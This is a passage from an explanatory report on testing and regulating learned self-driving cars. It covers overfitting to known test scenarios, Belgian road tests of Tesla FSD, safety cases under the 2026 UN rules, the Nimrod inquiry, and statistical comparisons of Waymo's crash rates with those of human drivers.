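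Learned driving makes overfitting to a known test easier to do and harder to notice. A programmer who wanted a hand-coded car to pass the test might have to write a special case, which a reviewer could find. The developer of a learned policy can instead add a few thousand variations of the test to the training data. The developer may not think of this as cheating, because such cars normally improve by training on difficult situations.

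An authority can limit this by hiding its scenarios, or by randomizing and updating them as the International Transport Forum recommends. Each remedy has a cost for openness:

- **Hiding the scenarios** prevents developers from training on them. But the public then can't judge whether the test was hard or fair, and a developer that fails has trouble contesting the result.
- **Drawing cases at random** lets the authority publish the situation, the ranges and the scoring rule, while nobody knows the exact cases beforehand. Two cars may get draws of different difficulty, though, so a comparison needs many runs or the same secret draw for both.
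- **Replacing scenarios regularly** limits how long a developer can prepare for any of them. But when a car scores 90 one year and 85 the next, people can't easily tell whether the car got worse or the test got harder.

An authority can recover much of the openness by publishing the cases after the test. For the red-light test, it could announce the six parameters and their ranges in advance, draw 1,000 cases on the day, and later release them with the results. Those cases could no longer be used in official tests, but researchers could rerun them and check the scoring.

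The Forum describes one source of new scenarios, a British database called Safety Pool that has gathered 250,000 of them. Contributors earn credits for scenarios that are valid and unlike the existing ones, and exchange these for access to the rest. This gives companies a reason to share what they have learned. It also gives developers access to the pool, so an authority that draws its test from it would still need to vary the details.

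### Tests by people outside the company

Outsiders can test a car without access to its software. The Belgian road-safety group johanna.be, which campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, tested Tesla's FSD in a Model 3 for about 400 km over three days in July 2026. It published its findings on September 24 in *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026). The group chose streets where speed matters most to people outside the car: zones with a 30 km/h limit, residential "home zones" with a 20 km/h limit, and cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids drivers to overtake cyclists.

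In the Brussels region, the car exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 stretches with a 30 km/h limit and in 5 of 12 home zones, according to Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026). On roughly 90 percent of the 30 km/h stretches, the screen showed the driver a limit that was too high. In some cases it showed that the car had recognized the 30 km/h sign, then returned to 50. The screen also did not show the correct limit on any of the six cycle streets, according to the group's report, quoted in Landymore's *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (2026). The car repeatedly tried to pass cyclists there, and the driver had to stop several attempts. The group also found that the car was generally cautious and courteous toward pedestrians and cyclists, and often yielded to them.

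One of the most quoted results is an average speed of 44 km/h on the stretches where the car was speeding, which johanna.be gives on its website and Landymore repeats. Carscoops explains that the group averaged the highest speed from each stretch, so 44 km/h was not the car's typical speed. The figure doesn't distinguish a car that briefly reached 44 km/h from one that drove at that speed the whole way, though both would have broken the limit.

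The test was small, covering one car and one software version, 14.2.2.6. The car sped on 16 of 29 stretches. Even if these had been a random sample, the true share with speeding could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. But a small test can show that a problem exists much more easily than it can show that a car is safe. This result is enough to conclude, without 30,000 runs, that the car has trouble with 30 km/h zones.

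The choice of streets mattered more than the distance. Alvarez (2026) reported in *Tesla completes Belgium's 5,000-km FSD Supervised local road tests* that Tesla had completed 5,000 km of road tests in Belgium by June, more than twelve times the distance of the group's tests. Belgium later authorized the system. Comparing the two sets of tests would require knowing how many 30 km/h zones and cycle streets Tesla's tests included, and what the testers counted as a failure.

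Tesla might not count all of this speeding as a failure. In *Article 39*, a page supporting its request for exemptions from European rules, Tesla asks to let FSD match its speed to surrounding traffic "even when this exceeds the detected speed limit". Anticipating this kind of objection, the group had set the speed offset to zero and turned off the setting that adapts the maximum speed to the context, so the driver had not asked the car to go faster. Matching the traffic also would not explain why the screen showed the wrong limit.

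Tesla did not respond to requests for comment from Reuters, whose report Claims Journal published as *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). RDW, the Dutch authority that first approved FSD in Europe, said it would consider the findings in its monitoring. A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry called FSD "a learning system" that adapts over time and said that the driver remains fully responsible. Calling it a learning system is misleading if it suggests that each car will learn the local rules by driving there. A supervising driver who trusts the limit on the screen is also less likely to notice that the car is speeding.

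Campaign groups can choose revealing streets for a test, but they rarely have the money to repeat it for every car and software update. Permanent programs can cover more cars and updates. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, also grades driver assistance. *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* reports that the Tesla Model S scored 30 percent for assisting the driver and keeping them engaged and 94 percent for its safety backup, a gap that its overall grade of "Moderate" does not show.

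Mcity, the University of Michigan's test center for automated vehicles, has proposed a two-part exam for self-driving cars. In the Driver Licensing Test, the car has to handle a set of controlled scenarios. In the Driving Intelligence Test, it drives in realistic traffic so testers can estimate how often it would crash. The exam requires both because a car could pass every scenario in the first test and still have an unacceptable crash rate in the second.

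A pass in such an exam would apply to the software version tested. The International Transport Forum suggests that cars be recertified when their hardware or software changes beyond a certain threshold. Outsiders would find it hard to judge the size of a change to a learned policy, because retraining a network to read Belgian speed signs can alter any of its weights, including those that make it stop at a red light. Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD less than two months after the Belgian findings came out. Testers would have to drive the same streets again to check whether it reads the signs correctly, and repeat the red-light tests to check that nothing else got worse.

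## Reading the developer's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. When a developer wants to put a car on the road without a supervising driver, the safety case is meant to bring together the simulator runs, track tests, road miles, description of the runtime guard, notes on the training data and plan for monitoring the fleet. Because the developer writes it, an outside reader should mostly look for places where the argument would be just as convincing if the car were unsafe.

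Engineers build safety cases from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car stops at red lights in heavy rain". The evidence might be 5,000 simulated approaches in rain. The argument, which writers often skimp on, explains why the evidence supports the claim. In this example, it would need to explain why results from simulated rain should hold in real rain.

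A defeater is a reason a claim might be false, or the evidence might not support it. "The simulator does not put water droplets on the lens" is a defeater for the claim about rain. The developer can answer it with a track test, narrow the claim to light rain, or admit that the doubt remains.

### A small case for the red light

"The car does not enter on red" makes a poor top claim because no amount of testing could establish it. Testers could check a claim that, within its operational design domain, the car enters against a red light at most once in, say, a million approaches. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars making a total of 50,000 approaches a day would run one red light every 20 days on average. People can object to that before looking at any evidence, since engineering alone cannot settle how many violations are acceptable.

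The developer then needs supporting claims, and each of them has weak points.

| Supporting claim | Evidence the developer might offer | Defeater to raise |
|---|---|---|
| The developer counts the right events | A definition: the front bumper crosses the line after the signal turns red | The definition ignores flashing red signals |
| The car stops in the test cases | 3 million clean simulated approaches, the number that the rule of three requires | Many runs are near-copies, or the developer retrained on the failures and reran them |
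| The simulator matches the road | 50 track approaches with the same braking points | All 50 were in dry weather, and the car stopped every time |
| The test cases cover the operational design domain | Counts by weather, lighting and type of signal | Temporary signals at roadworks are missing |
| The runtime guard catches the network's mistakes | The guard braked in 99 of 100 forced errors | The guard gets the color of the light from the network |
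| Customers' cars run the tested version | Release records | The developer has retrained the network since |
| The developer will notice if the true rate is higher | Fleet monitoring | A car that misses a red light does not log a violation |

The guard deserves particular suspicion, because developers can use it to turn a mediocre failure rate into an excellent one. Suppose the network starts to run a red light once in 10,000 approaches and the guard stops it 99 times out of 100. Multiplying the two failure rates gives one red light run per million approaches. This calculation assumes that the guard catches the network's real mistakes as reliably as it caught the errors that testers forced.

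If half of the real mistakes happen because the network did not recognize the light, and the guard relies on the network to recognize it, the guard misses that entire half. The car then runs about one red light in 20,000, fifty times the claimed rate, even though both of the developer's original measurements could still be correct. The guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues built for an end-to-end network also gets most of its information from the network.

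The claim about monitoring has a similar flaw, but a city may be able to check it. If the city's signal controllers record when each light changed, officials can compare those times with when the cars crossed the stop line, and so count red-light violations without relying on what the cars detected.

### What end-to-end learning does to the argument

In a modular system, the developer can divide the top claim among the parts. In every 10 million approaches to a red light, the perception software is allowed to miss the light 6 times, the planner to fail to command a stop once, and the brakes to fall short 3 times. That adds up to 10 failures in 10 million approaches, or one in a million. The total is a valid upper limit even if the faults tend to occur together, as long as every violation involves at least one part failing its requirement.

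A critical reader would question that last condition. The perception software might report the red light within its permitted half second, while the planner was designed to receive that report sooner. Both parts would meet their requirements, and the car would still cross the line. But the reader can at least inspect a list of requirements, each with its own tests.

An end-to-end system has no separate planner that can be held to a limit of one failure in 10 million, and even if the system reports a red signal, its planned path might not depend on that report. The safety argument therefore has to rest mainly on how the whole car behaves over millions of varied approaches to signals, rather than on a proof about a few lines of planning code.

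Evidence about training data can support this argument but cannot replace it. A count of 200,000 approaches to red lights at night in the training data makes it more plausible that the network learned to stop at night, but does not show that it did. A guard restores some of the old structure, because engineers can give it its own requirement and test it separately. Monitoring after release has to catch the failures that the tests missed.

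In 2021, researchers at the University of York published Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method for arguing that a learned component is safe. It has six stages, each of which produces part of the argument. The developer defines the component's role, derives safety requirements for it, justifies the data, justifies the training, verifies the trained model, and checks it again once it is part of the larger system.

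AMLAS is easiest to apply to a network with a narrow task, such as finding traffic lights in an image. The developer starts from a requirement that the system's designers have assigned to the network. For an end-to-end policy, that requirement is close to "drive safely", so the developer still has to do most of the work of breaking it down.

The method's criteria for data also change meaning when a network learns by imitating drivers. One criterion is that developers must show the data is accurate. For a traffic light detector, that means people labeled red lights as red. For a network that imitates drivers, the label is whatever the driver did. A recording of someone running a red light can be accurate and still be a bad example, so the developer has to argue that the recorded drivers were worth copying.

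Retraining an end-to-end network weakens the evidence about everything it does, whereas replacing the brakes in a modular car leaves much of the evidence about its traffic light detector valid. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed to a UN group that authorities oversee how a company manages its AI, including its data, testing and control of changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that summarizes working papers on vehicle rules, this would avoid product-specific AI tests and the need to approve each model update again. Developers would save a great deal of time, but regulators would rely on the company's procedures just when the evidence about the car's behavior had gone out of date.

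### UL 4600 and the developers' frameworks

UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 by the American safety organization UL, covers the safety case for the whole automated vehicle. It gives long lists of topics and known pitfalls for the developer to address and calls for an independent assessment, but it does not set a pass mark for driving or prescribe a design. The lists help readers spot missing hazards, which are hard to notice in a well-written document. But a developer can address every topic badly, so conforming to UL 4600 is better evidence that a case is complete than that its conclusion is right.

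Waymo described its approach in a 2023 paper, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*. The paper's top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk, and it sorts hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards include a camera failing in front of a traffic light. Behavioral hazards arise when the equipment works but the car decides wrongly. Operational hazards arise while the service is running, for example when a power cut darkens the signals and cars need help from remote staff. The paper also covers how to assess whether the case is credible. In a 2025 follow-up, Waymo set out criteria for judging the remaining risk of each new software version before approving its release.

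These layers suit learned driving fairly well because behavioral hazards do not have to be traced to a single piece of software. Waymo's papers explain how the company builds and judges its safety case, but they do not include the full case with its evidence. For example, they show that Waymo considers red lights, but not how many approaches to red lights it tested or which ones the car failed.

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, published a safety case framework in 2021 with five main claims: that the vehicle is proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Comparable documents from developers of more purely end-to-end systems are harder to find. NVIDIA's design with Mercedes, in which a rule-based system runs beside the learned one, provides part of a safety argument, but a reader would want to know how often both systems fail at the same intersections.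 If a safety case cites the written reasons produced by NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, the tests by Manalu and colleagues already provide a reason to doubt that evidence.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On June 24, 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules, WP.29, adopted two texts on automated driving systems that make the safety case central. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that there are two texts because the countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before sale, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is for a group that includes the United States, China and Canada. The GTR is a template, and each country decides whether to write it into national law.

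Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the expected wait at about a month, but the formal treaty procedure takes longer. On July 30, the United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's member countries of "draft" Regulation No. [185], with the number still in brackets. The regulation takes effect after six months unless more than one-fifth of those countries object, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027. A favorable vote is enough to formally establish the GTR as a UN text, and countries then begin their own procedures, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

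Neither text covers driver assistance, so Tesla's FSD (Supervised) does not need a safety case under these rules. A driverless taxi would need one in a country that applies them.

The January 2026 draft of the GTR has short requirements for the driving itself, with no thresholds. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* reports the rule that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The draft also required the system to "comply with traffic rules", as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, noted in its comments to NHTSA. These rules leave out almost everything a tester needs to know about behaviour at a red light, so the manufacturer has to fill in the details and defend them.

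A developer supports its safety case partly with a safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life. Auditors check whether the company follows them. For a claim that the car stops at red lights, they might ask who can block the release of a retrained network and what happens after a passenger reports that a car ran a light.

In the safety case, the manufacturer describes the system, sets out the safety concept, and argues from evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. The evidence comes from simulation, track tests and real roads. Manufacturers have to show that their simulation tools are credible, and the January draft extended this to the qualifications of the staff who run them. The Alliance thought this too prescriptive and wanted authorities to look at the reliability of the results. The objection is reasonable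 because qualified people can build a poor simulator, but an authority that sees only results may have trouble telling why they are wrong.

After release, manufacturers must monitor the cars. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes prompt reports of critical events, follow-up reports within 30 days where required, and annual safety data. Its examples of reportable events include collisions, emergency maneuvers and driving outside the operational design domain. They do not include running a red light without a collision, so a reader of the safety case should check whether the company counts such events anyway. The framework also assumes that the driving software does not keep learning in the car, so the safety case describes a version that stays fixed at least until the next update.

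The authority audits the management system, assesses the test facilities and simulators, and reviews the safety case. It may also run its own confirmatory tests, which were optional for each country under the January draft of the GTR.

### Why there is no fixed driving test

At a WP.29 meeting in March 2026, Japan's representative said that the rules rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An earlier EU regulation, available on EUR-Lex, explains that automated driving systems are so complex that tests need to be supplemented with documentation from the manufacturer.

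A fixed test carries the risk that developers would train for it. The same rules also have to fit both a highway system that hands control back to a driver and a taxi with no steering wheel. Regulators have not agreed on the numbers for performance standards, and the Alliance quotes NHTSA's admission in January 2025 that the data, methods and metrics for such standards "do not yet exist".

Tests are still needed. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organization, found in a December 2024 survey that 59 percent of US adults strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles, and another 20 percent somewhat supported one. Such a test would be a sensible minimum, because a car that cannot detect a pedestrian as well as a person can should not be approved, however good the argument for its safety. Countries can also be more specific than the global text. China's representative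 told the UN working party in January that China's national regulation would add more detailed provisions to it.

### What the draft guidance asks for

A separate guidance document, still a draft in late 2026, is meant to help manufacturers and authorities interpret the rules. It could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The draft explains the rules and gives examples of evidence, including for safety cases and simulators, but GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) notes that it introduces no new obligations.

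The safety case's treatment of the human benchmark matters most to a critical reader. The rules require a system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes a proposed amendment under which manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply this concept. They may use different approaches, and none is presumed better.

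One company might compare its car with crash statistics for human drivers, and another with a computer model of an attentive driver who reacts in three-quarters of a second. Each could conclude that its car meets its benchmark, but the results would not be comparable. The developer's definition of the human driver it uses for comparison is therefore one of the first things to read.

In a September 2026 paper, the United Kingdom pointed to requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no specific provision for assessing them, and to assessment provisions with no matching requirement. An authority's approval therefore does not necessarily mean that an assessor examined every duty in the regulation.

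End-to-end systems are on the agenda for the next round of work, which begins in The Hague on December 7, 2026, with draft amendments due by January 2029. Siddartha Khastgir, in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), praised the regulation as technology neutral. Japan has nonetheless asked the working group to consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. Its paper cites the difficulty of seeing how these systems make decisions, reproducing their behavior, and finding the cause of an accident. For now, the same general rules apply to a hand-coded planner and a network with billions of weights, even though their safety cases would look very different.

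### Who gets to check the case

The January draft included independent review, but the Alliance complained that it did not specify whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company. The Alliance wants manufacturers to be allowed to use their own staff, with enough organizational separation. It argues that outside reviewers would be scarce and would need access to proprietary information. It also asks who would be responsible if a reviewer approved a case and the car later proved unsafe.

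In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the Alliance opposes requiring them to get a safety case approved before deployment. It would accept audits of documents, with NHTSA concentrating on problems that appear on the road. Consumer Reports warned NHTSA that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without meaningful independent evaluation.

The Alliance argues that no jurisdiction yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth that the GTR envisages. This is plausible, though an industry group has reasons to argue it. To check the red-light case properly, an assessor would need to understand the simulator, the sampling of test cases, the training data and the guard. If authorities lack people who can do this, they have more reason to hire them before approving many cars than to leave the judgment to the manufacturer.

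Another difficulty is that some countries accept each other's approvals. Switzerland asked whether the required competencies also applied to authorities that receive an approval from another country, and the United Kingdom answered that they applied only to the authority that grants it. A city official may therefore have cars on the city's streets whose safety case was read only by an authority in another country.

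A carmaker that buys its driving software may not hold all the evidence, because the supplier may know far more about the training data. The United Kingdom has studied whether authorities could approve an automated driving system as a separate unit, which would spare them repeated assessments. Its paper lists withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the possible problems.

### The Nimrod safety case

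Independent review matters because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made this objection to safety cases in general.

On September 2, 2006, a British Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems, the defense ministry's Nimrod team and the consultancy QinetiQ had worked on a safety case for the aircraft type over the preceding years. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded that the safety case was full of errors, had missed the key dangers, and had wasted the best chance of preventing the accident.

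He traced much of the failure to an assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, so the work became an exercise in documenting what everyone already believed. When BAE Systems handed over its part, it had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, yet the project moved on as though the work were nearly finished.

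A developer of learned driving could easily make the same mistake by saying "the system has already driven a billion miles", which is much like saying "the aircraft has flown for 30 years". The mileage is even weaker evidence if people supervised the driving.

The comparison is limited because the Nimrod's safety case was written decades after engineers designed the aircraft, while a car developer can build its case alongside the software and change the design when the argument fails. But the inquiry also shows that independent review, the most popular remedy, can fail. QinetiQ was an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that it had not done that job properly. Independent review is reassuring only if the assessor had time, access and a real opportunity to refuse approval.

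Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases" and make them shorter and easier to understand, so that authors would think about what could go wrong. Readers can easily miss an unanswered question in a document of several thousand pages.

### Giving the claim a way to fail

Writing down defeaters helps, provided that the developer doesn't list only the ones it can answer. An assessor can ask for the complete list, including doubts that staff raised and managers closed, and then add more. People outside the company can also suggest defeaters. The Belgian tests in which FSD repeatedly exceeded 30 km/h limits would be a strong defeater for any claim that the tested version reliably follows local speed limits. The developer would have to fix the car, narrow the claim or explain why the tests did not count.

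Safety performance indicators go further by connecting a claim to measurements that could prove it wrong. UL 4600 makes them part of the safety case. For the red-light claim, the obvious indicator is violations per million approaches. At 50,000 approaches a day, the fleet makes 1.5 million in 30 days, so a true rate of one in a million would produce 1.5 violations on average. If violations were independent, six or more would occur in fewer than one in 200 such periods. A developer that saw six should conclude that the claim is probably false, even if no one was hurt.

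The developer could also track how often the guard intervenes, which could reveal a problem before a car runs a red light. Its safety case assumed one network error in 10,000 approaches, or about five a day across the fleet. If the guard is braking for red lights 25 times a day, either the network is worse than claimed or the guard is stopping cars unnecessarily. Both possibilities need investigation.

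An October 2026 European Commission paper, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, tested warning measures of this kind on SHRP2, a dataset containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. It scored how well each measure distinguished crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and the time left before a collision at current speeds scored 0.832. These results are encouraging, but SHRP2 records human drivers. A learned policy may fail in ways these measures do not detect, such as running a red light on an empty road, where distance to the vehicle ahead is little help.

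An indicator also needs a threshold and a consequence that the developer commits to in advance. Otherwise, after six violations, the developer can blame three on confusing signals and dismiss the rest as normal variation. Assessors should ask how many violations would lead the developer to withdraw the software, and who has the authority to withdraw it.

### What a public summary can convey

The public is unlikely to see a complete safety case under the new UN rules. The detailed accounts by Sidley and by Sandhu and colleagues describe duties to document, submit and report information to authorities, but neither mentions a duty to publish the case. The rules do require guidance for users on how the system works and its limits, according to FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). This guidance is useful to passengers but does not include the argument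 that the car is safe. Countries could require more, and the Alliance itself suggests redacted public versions "where appropriate".

Even regulators may work from a summary. For one approval scheme, the engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) proposed a "safety case report" that would give the regulator the necessary information without the full cases, which might be impractical to scrutinize. This is reasonable as long as the assessor can consult the full case at any point, because a developer who alone decides what goes into the summary could leave out a weak part of the argument.

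A good public summary of the red-light case could fit on two pages. It would give the claimed rate, the software version, the conditions in which the claim holds, the number and type of tests, the remaining doubts, and the threshold at which the company would stop the cars. It would also name the assessor and describe any disagreements. From this, a journalist could notice that the tests included no temporary signals, and a city could compare the claimed rate with its own signal records.

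The summary could not show whether the 3 million simulated approaches were really varied, or whether the guard fails when the network does. To find out, someone has to examine the test records and the design. If only the company has done so, it should state that in the summary, next to the claimed rate.

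## Counting what happens on the road

Once cars are in service, outsiders can check a developer's claims against what happens in traffic without access to the software. If they know how often the cars crashed and how far they drove, they can compare a learned driver with human drivers the way an insurer compares two groups of people.

The calculation divides the fleet's crashes per mile by the crashes per mile of people driving on similar roads. A ratio of 0.5 means the fleet has half as many crashes per mile. Most disputes are about which crashes and which miles to count.

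### One fleet, three crash rates

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US car insurers, studied Waymo's driverless taxis from 2021 to 2024. The study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), took crash data from reports that companies must file with NHTSA and mileage from Waymo, whose cars had driven about 50 million miles with no human driver. Human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, were involved in 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

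Crash data for driverless cars and human drivers aren't directly comparable. The federal rules of the time counted a scraped undercarriage from turning into a parking lot as a crash, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), while about half of human drivers' crashes go unreported. The researchers therefore read every report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, disregarding the car's expensive sensors and well-known brand. For Waymo's 372 driverless crashes, their answer was "no" in 308 cases, "maybe" in 39 and "yes" in 25.

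| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 372 | 7.4 | 83% more |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% fewer |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.5 | 88% fewer |

Teoh and colleagues published the 68 percent figure, and the other two percentages can be calculated from their counts. Including the "maybe" cases was the cautious choice. Someone who simply divided the federal reports by Waymo's mileage would conclude that the taxis crash nearly twice as often as human drivers.

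Another mistake is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. Waymo explains on its safety page that US police reports for 2022 cover 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the fair comparison is 3.3. A critic who used 1.9 would make the fleet look about 1.7 times as bad, relative to the national rate, as it is.

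Chance also matters, especially when crashes are few. If the human side has so many crashes that its own random variation is negligible, an approximate 95 percent interval is

ratio × e^(±1.96/√n)

where n is the number of crashes in the fleet and e is about 2.718. With 64 crashes and a ratio of 0.32, this gives 0.25 to 0.40, the same interval that the researchers published. Waymo's cars had somewhere between 60 and 75 percent fewer crashes. For crashes with cyclists, the ratio was 1.19, which sounds bad, but it came from three crashes and the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. Three crashes can't show whether cyclists were safer or less safe around these cars.

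### How many miles it takes

People care most about deaths, but deaths are so rare that they take the longest to count. Kalra and Paddock (2016), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, calculated in *Driving to safety* how far a fleet would have to drive without a single death to show that its death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

The calculation is the rule of three again, with miles in place of approaches to a red light. If R is the probability of getting through one mile without a death and C is the required confidence, the number of miles is

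n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the cars would have to drive about 435 million miles in total.

More common events shorten the wait. Kalra and Paddock made the calculation for reported injuries and reported crashes too, and for two harder questions.

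| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100M miles) | Injuries (77) | Crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than this, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| It is better than human drivers, if it is really 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

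Measuring a rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 events, because (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96. At the human death rate, a fleet would drive 8.8 billion miles before 96 deaths occurred. The last row allows a one-in-five chance of missing the improvement. Large improvements can be proved in far fewer miles than small ones. A fleet with a death rate 5 percent below the human rate would need 215 billion miles to prove it.

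However, a good injury record does not prove that the death rate is low. Suppose a learned policy avoids most ordinary collisions but, once in 100 million miles, drives through a red light at full speed and kills someone. That crash would add about 1 percent to a human-like injury rate of 77 per 100 million miles, but 92 percent to a death rate of 1.09 over the same distance.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release. Waymo has now driven 271.3 million driverless miles, close to the 275 million in their first calculation, but it drove many of them with customers on board. The total also doesn't prove that its cars cause no more deaths than human drivers do. The calculation requires all 275 million miles to be free of deaths, and its benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles covers every kind of road and vehicle, including freeways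 and motorcycles. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful result on deaths, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's safety page covers five urban areas through June 2026. For its benchmark of human drivers, the company uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human injury figure because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

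| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer | 84–98% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer | 77–85% |

Waymo draws its intervals as error bars on charts. The intervals in the table come from Waymo's crash counts and the formula above, so they may differ slightly from Waymo's own. They account for chance but not for the possibility that the benchmark is wrong. The top row is based on only three Waymo crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have about 58, and that difference is too large to be luck.

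A car that ran red lights would eventually collide with another vehicle at an intersection. Waymo counts 15 such crashes with injuries, 96 percent fewer than the 404 expected. This is strong evidence that its cars are rarely in these crashes, whoever is at fault, but it doesn't measure how often they run a red light without hitting anything.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published the latest peer-reviewed version of this analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and the largest reduction was in those same intersection crashes. Waymo says it still uses the methods from its published papers, but journal reviewers have not checked the newer totals.

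The benchmark deserves as much attention as Waymo's crashes. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. An IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 for the San Francisco urban area. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise that to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because Waymo's benchmark is weighted toward busy city streets while the IIHS figure averages a whole urban area. Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco than its own benchmark, and 76 percent fewer in the IIHS comparison, which covered earlier years and counted injuries more strictly.

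Waymo's adjustment is sensible for a taxi service that operates mostly downtown. Its effect is very large, so it's fortunate that Waymo publishes the map data others need to redo it. Teoh and colleagues counted crashes of every severity and found that Waymo's crash rate was only 35 percent below that of human drivers in San Francisco, compared with 76 percent in Phoenix. Streetsblog's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain some of the difference.

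### Is the comparison fair?

The most common complaint, made in the Streetsblog headline, is that the average human driver is a poor standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on today's roads, which those people use, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive drivers cover. Both points are right, since a fleet can make a city safer than it is now and still drive less safely than a careful and competent human. Teoh and colleagues caution that a crash rate below the human one doesn't make a deployment "safe".

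According to Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem*, David Zipper of MIT has argued that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. His objection depends mostly on comparing equivalent trips, and it holds for that narrower comparison. Waymo's benchmark matches places and types of road but not trips, and the company says there is no public crash and mileage data for human taxi and ride-hailing drivers.

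Waymo's cars are fairly new, and newer cars crash less and protect people better, but this seems to explain very little of the difference between Waymo's insurance claims and those of human drivers. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million driverless miles. Bodily injury claims were 92 percent lower than for human drivers in general and 90 percent lower than for people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Property damage claims were 88 and 86 percent lower, respectively.

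Empty cars are a more serious complication, because a taxi on its way to its next customer has nobody inside to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS comparison, 31 involved empty cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured the effect across all operators, among crashes serious enough to involve an injury, a tow truck or an airbag. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless cars' crashes and 66 percent of the human drivers' crashes. Among occupied driverless cars, the figure was 44 percent, so empty cars account for about two-fifths of the gap.

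Waymo answers that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Its airbag crashes and injury crashes are both down by 82 percent, which makes it hard to attribute most of the improvement to empty seats, though they surely account for some of the reduction in injuries.

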